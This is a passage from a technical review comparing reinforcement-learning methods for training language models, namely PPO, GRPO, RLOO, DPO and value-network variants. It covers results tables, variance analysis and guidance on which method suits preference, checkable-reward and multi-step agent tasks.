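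Graded rewards have no such floor. In Pendulum, a simulated control task, Wei and colleagues measured how much the standard deviation varied between groups. In one setting the 95th percentile grew to 657 times the 5th, so dividing by the standard deviation gave groups with almost nothing to learn from as much weight as informative ones. GRPO did worse than Dr. GRPO in that setting, although the two were almost equal in every other control setting. Reward models also give graded scores, so the division could cause more trouble in preference training than in training with an answer checker.

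The original GRPO also introduces a bias by averaging the loss over the tokens of each response. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so longer wrong answers are penalised less per token. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as a response to an optimisation bias and to the artificial growth in response length that came with GRPO. Dr. GRPO drops both the division by length and the division by $\sigma_R$.

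### Preference training: how strong was the PPO baseline?

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues made the best-known case against PPO for preference training. They argued that PPO guards against large, destructive updates, which are a danger when a policy starts from random weights but rare when it starts from a fine-tuned language model. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to be helpful and harmless in dialogue. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with the original texts in the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

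| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient for each token, with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, minus the average past reward | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

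RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points, but the second row suggests that removing the value network was not the main reason. The method in that row still trains a network to supply its baseline, but it drops the clip and the importance ratio and sets $\lambda$ to 1. On Llama, those changes gained 20 points. Replacing the learned baseline with a simple average gained only three more, and comparing four responses to the same prompt added another nine.

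The PPO run on Llama also appears to have failed. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, and had much higher perplexity than RLOO's. Such short replies resemble the length collapse seen in other PPO runs, so the comparison may reflect this PPO setup more than PPO in general.

Better-tuned PPO has done well on the same kind of task. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues implemented PPO carefully and used it to train Pythia-6.9B, whose summaries of Reddit posts beat the human references nearly 80% of the time. That is about the same as RLOO's 77.9% and far above the 67.6% that Ahmadian and colleagues got from PPO. The judges were different versions of GPT, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that careful implementation can close most of the gap.

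DPO's results support the same reading. DPO learns from a fixed dataset of comparisons, without sampling new responses from the policy during training. It easily beat PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue tests, but *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found PPO modestly better.

There is little recent evidence on how the methods compare when rewards are based on judgement. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on open-ended prompts, with a second model grading each response against a written rubric. Its method, BPCO, uses a value network and one response per prompt. BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached about the same reward. Because the rewards came from the grading model, they can't show whether either policy was exploiting it.

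### Checkable rewards: the answer depends on batch size

Wei and colleagues made the most careful comparison on checkable rewards. They gave PPO and GRPO the same starting policy, the same objective and the same number of responses per update, and changed only the advantage calculation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 mathematics problems with three random seeds, and Qwen3.5-4B on command-line tasks in a terminal, with up to 64 turns per task and one seed. PPO used a pretrained value network and a $\lambda$ that depended on response length, as in VAPO. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks, with PPO at a middle setting for $\lambda$.

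| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

PPO led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew. With 4 or 16 responses per update, PPO had a higher average than GRPO at all three values of $\lambda$ that Wei and colleagues tried in mathematics, so its lead didn't depend on choosing the best one.

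They explain the pattern by asking how closely an update points along the true gradient. Let $\mu$ be the average of a method's gradient estimates and $c$ the cosine of the angle between $\mu$ and the true gradient. A value of 1 means that the method is right on average about the direction. Let $\nu$ be the variance of a single response's estimate divided by $\|\mu\|^2$. Averaging $B$ responses gives a vector with an average squared length of $\|\mu\|^2(1 + \nu/B)$, because the leftover noise makes it longer. Its average component along the true gradient is still $c\,\|\mu\|$, so the expected cosine is roughly

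$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Sampling more responses reduces $\nu/B$, but it can't raise the result above $c$. A value network can reduce the noise $\nu$, but errors in its predictions lower $c$.

Suppose that PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 200$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 128 responses, PPO's expected cosine is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.34. With 4,096 responses, PPO's is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.90. In general the two are equal at

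$$B^* = \frac{k\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - k}, \qquad k = \Big(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\Big)^2,$$

which is about 1,200 responses with these invented numbers. Wei and colleagues checked the formula in simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts, and it fitted closely. GRPO's noise there rose steeply as episodes got longer, from 144 with five actions to about 4,000 with 200 actions in the harder of the two tasks. For language models they have only the training scores, which follow the same pattern.

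The formula also explains the role of $\lambda$. In mathematics, PPO did worse than GRPO with 1,024 or more responses when it relied heavily on the value network's forecasts, but the two did equally well when it relied on them lightly. In the control tasks, setting $\lambda$ to 1, which uses the value network only as a baseline, worked as well as relying lightly on its forecasts.

The comparison changes somewhat when measured in GPU time. In the terminal runs, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours, against 342 for GRPO. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of value network pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Adding the full amount to one run brings its total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 responses, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

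In these runs, the value network received the reference solution in mathematics and the grading tests in the terminal tasks, while the policy received neither. Removing this information hardly changed the mathematics scores, but Wei and colleagues report no such check for the terminal tasks. The terminal results also come from only one training seed, so the advantage there is less certain than the size of the gap suggests.

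### Value networks without PPO's clip

Results for BPCO support the same conclusion with larger models. Qi, Zhou and Lee compared it with Dr. GRPO on mathematics, using the same number of responses per iteration. BPCO did clearly better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 40,000 problems. It also did better with one 30-billion-parameter model and about equally well with another. Besides using repairs from earlier work, BPCO limits the value network's predictions to the range of possible rewards and leaves the advantages unnormalised. Without those two changes, the same method stopped improving on AIME 2025 after 100 steps with one of the larger models. The comparison doesn't account for the value network's extra memory and computation.

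The same study also tested PPO's clip with a value network, which most work on clipping left out. On the small set of solvable problems from the DPPO study, PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. Replacing the ratio clip with DPPO's limit on the change in probability kept training stable with $\lambda = 1$, so BPCO includes that limit.

Wei and colleagues and Hou and colleagues also dropped the clip. Both groups ignore any token whose importance ratio leaves a wide range, whichever direction the update would push the ratio. These results are therefore good evidence for value networks but weaker evidence for PPO as published in 2017, which combines a value network with a clip.

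They also come mostly from batch sizes that favour a value network. Hou and colleagues used 128 responses per update, and BPCO's small test used 256. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, GRPO still did worse than the middle PPO setting at both sizes.

### Tasks with many steps

A value network should help most on long tasks, because one reward has to cover many decisions. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics and three tasks with several turns, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and WebShop, where the model has to find products on a simulated shopping site.

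| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

PPO's success rate was at least 1.7 times GRPO's on each multi-turn task, while the two were nearly equal on mathematics. Each score comes from 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. The scores are also the best each method reached in validation, so a method with a good score may have collapsed later.

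Hou and colleagues report smaller gains in a more realistic setting. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems with Python and to fix software bugs. Their method, SAO, scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real bugs. GRPO scored 93.5% and 27.0% with the same batch size and the same rule for ignoring tokens with extreme ratios. Without that rule, GRPO reached 84.2% on AIME before collapsing after about 160 steps. The rule therefore accounted for more of the improvement on AIME than SAO's value network did.

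Not all results favour PPO on longer tasks. In *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), PPO led GRPO by 90.6% to 85.4% on tasks that needed at least five steps. At ten steps GRPO led by 67.7% to 56.3%, and at 15 steps PPO quickly collapsed. *Agentic ESOpt* attributes this to the value network never learning to make useful predictions, because rewards were rare and came only at the end. The comparison isn't quite even. GRPO's reported scores are from the better of two sampling settings, one of which restricted the choice of tokens in the same way as the final test, whereas PPO trained with every token allowed.

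How well the value network is trained may explain much of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues pretrained their value network for 250 updates before the terminal runs, and Hou and colleagues call large-scale pretraining essential. *Li²SAO* (2026) tested a lighter version of SAO without the pretrained value network. This version fell well behind GRPO early in training and did worse on reasoning tasks, but better on agent tasks. Good forecasts from the value network are more useful on longer tasks, but harder to learn from one reward at the end.

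### Using the value network only when it helps

EVPO avoids a fixed choice. For each prompt, it checks whether the value network's predictions are better than the group average, and uses whichever is better. The check is explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}.$$

Let $P_B$ be the variance of the true values, which a single average misses, $P_A$ the variance of the network's errors, and $N$ the variance in rewards that no forecast could remove. If the errors are unrelated to that remaining randomness, the total variance of the rewards is $P_B + N$, and the variance left after subtracting the predictions is $P_A + N$. Therefore

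$$\text{EV} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + N}.$$

Explained variance is positive when the value network leaves less variance in the advantages than the average does, and negative when it leaves more. With $P_B = 0.04$ and $N = 0.16$, a network with an error variance of 0.01 has an explained variance of only 0.15, but it's still a better baseline than the average. If the error variance is 0.09, the explained variance is −0.25 and the network makes the advantages noisier than the average would.

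Pan and colleagues also tested whether a poor value network causes poor training. The more noise they added to a trained network's predictions, the worse the policy became. Learning was faster and steadier when they used the average reward for the first 25 or 50 steps, or when they trained the value network alone for 200 steps. In their Sokoban run, PPO's explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps, so an unprepared value network can harm training for a long time.

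The guarantee that EVPO never has more variance than either fixed choice applies to the spread of the advantages, not to the noise in the policy's update. Explained variance ignores a constant error. If every prediction is 0.5 too high, explained variance doesn't change, but every advantage falls by 0.5, which can make the gradient much noisier. EVPO also has the overhead of both approaches, since it needs a value network and several responses per prompt.

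*Li²SAO* samples a group of responses per prompt only at the start of training, while the value network is still unreliable. During this period, the policy learns from comparisons within each group, and the same groups provide the value network's training targets. The method then switches to one response per prompt.

### What developers report using

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) lists systems from DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax, all described in 2025, as trained without a value network. But it argues that the instability that led developers to abandon value networks comes from how the policy is updated, and that it lessens when each update is small and low-noise.

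Some developers have since chosen differently for agents. Hou and colleagues say that SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters from Z.ai. Two of them had been interns at the company. *T1* (2026) describes a command-line agent trained with PPO, using the usual clipping range and a value network as large as the policy. Before the main run, its developers trained the value network on a full pass through about 15,000 tasks.

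The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives practical reasons for using PPO to train a coding agent. Agent software often splits one session into several training examples, for instance when it shortens the history or hands part of the work to a second agent. These examples have the same final outcome but different beginnings, so it's unclear which ones belong in a group. A value network can assess each example separately, and PPO can penalise a single bad tool call without lowering the probability of everything else in the session.

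That design lets the value network see the final result and later turns of the session during training, which is questionable. Wei and colleagues point out that extra information is safe if it's independent of the token being judged, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition, but the final result doesn't, because the policy's tokens help determine it. In the extreme case, a network that copied the final reward would make every advantage zero, so the policy would learn nothing.

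The KAT-Coder team also found that many failures they had blamed on the algorithm came from the test environment. About 16% of early sessions had at least one fault in the sandbox, the isolated system where the agent runs its code, and some of these faults produced a wrong reward. After the team reduced such errors to below 2%, collapses became roughly ten times rarer. A comparison of PPO and GRPO in a faulty environment could easily measure how well each method tolerates false rewards instead of how well it learns from correct ones.

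### Which choice suits which task

For preference training with fairly short responses, RLOO is the better default. It did best in the main comparison and needs no value network, though PPO probably comes close with careful tuning. For single-turn problems with an answer checker, GRPO or Dr. GRPO is a sensible choice if each update uses about 1,000 responses or more, because a value network then adds computation without a clear gain. With a few hundred responses or fewer per update, a pretrained value network is probably worth the extra computation.

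A value network is easiest to justify for agents whose sessions are long and take a lot of compute to generate, provided that its explained variance is above zero before the policy starts to rely on it. If engineers can't pretrain it, starting with group averages is safer. In some environments the policy gets only one attempt at each task, which rules out group comparisons. The alternatives are a value network or a running average of past rewards. Hou and colleagues tried an average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, which worked fairly well but much less well than their value network.
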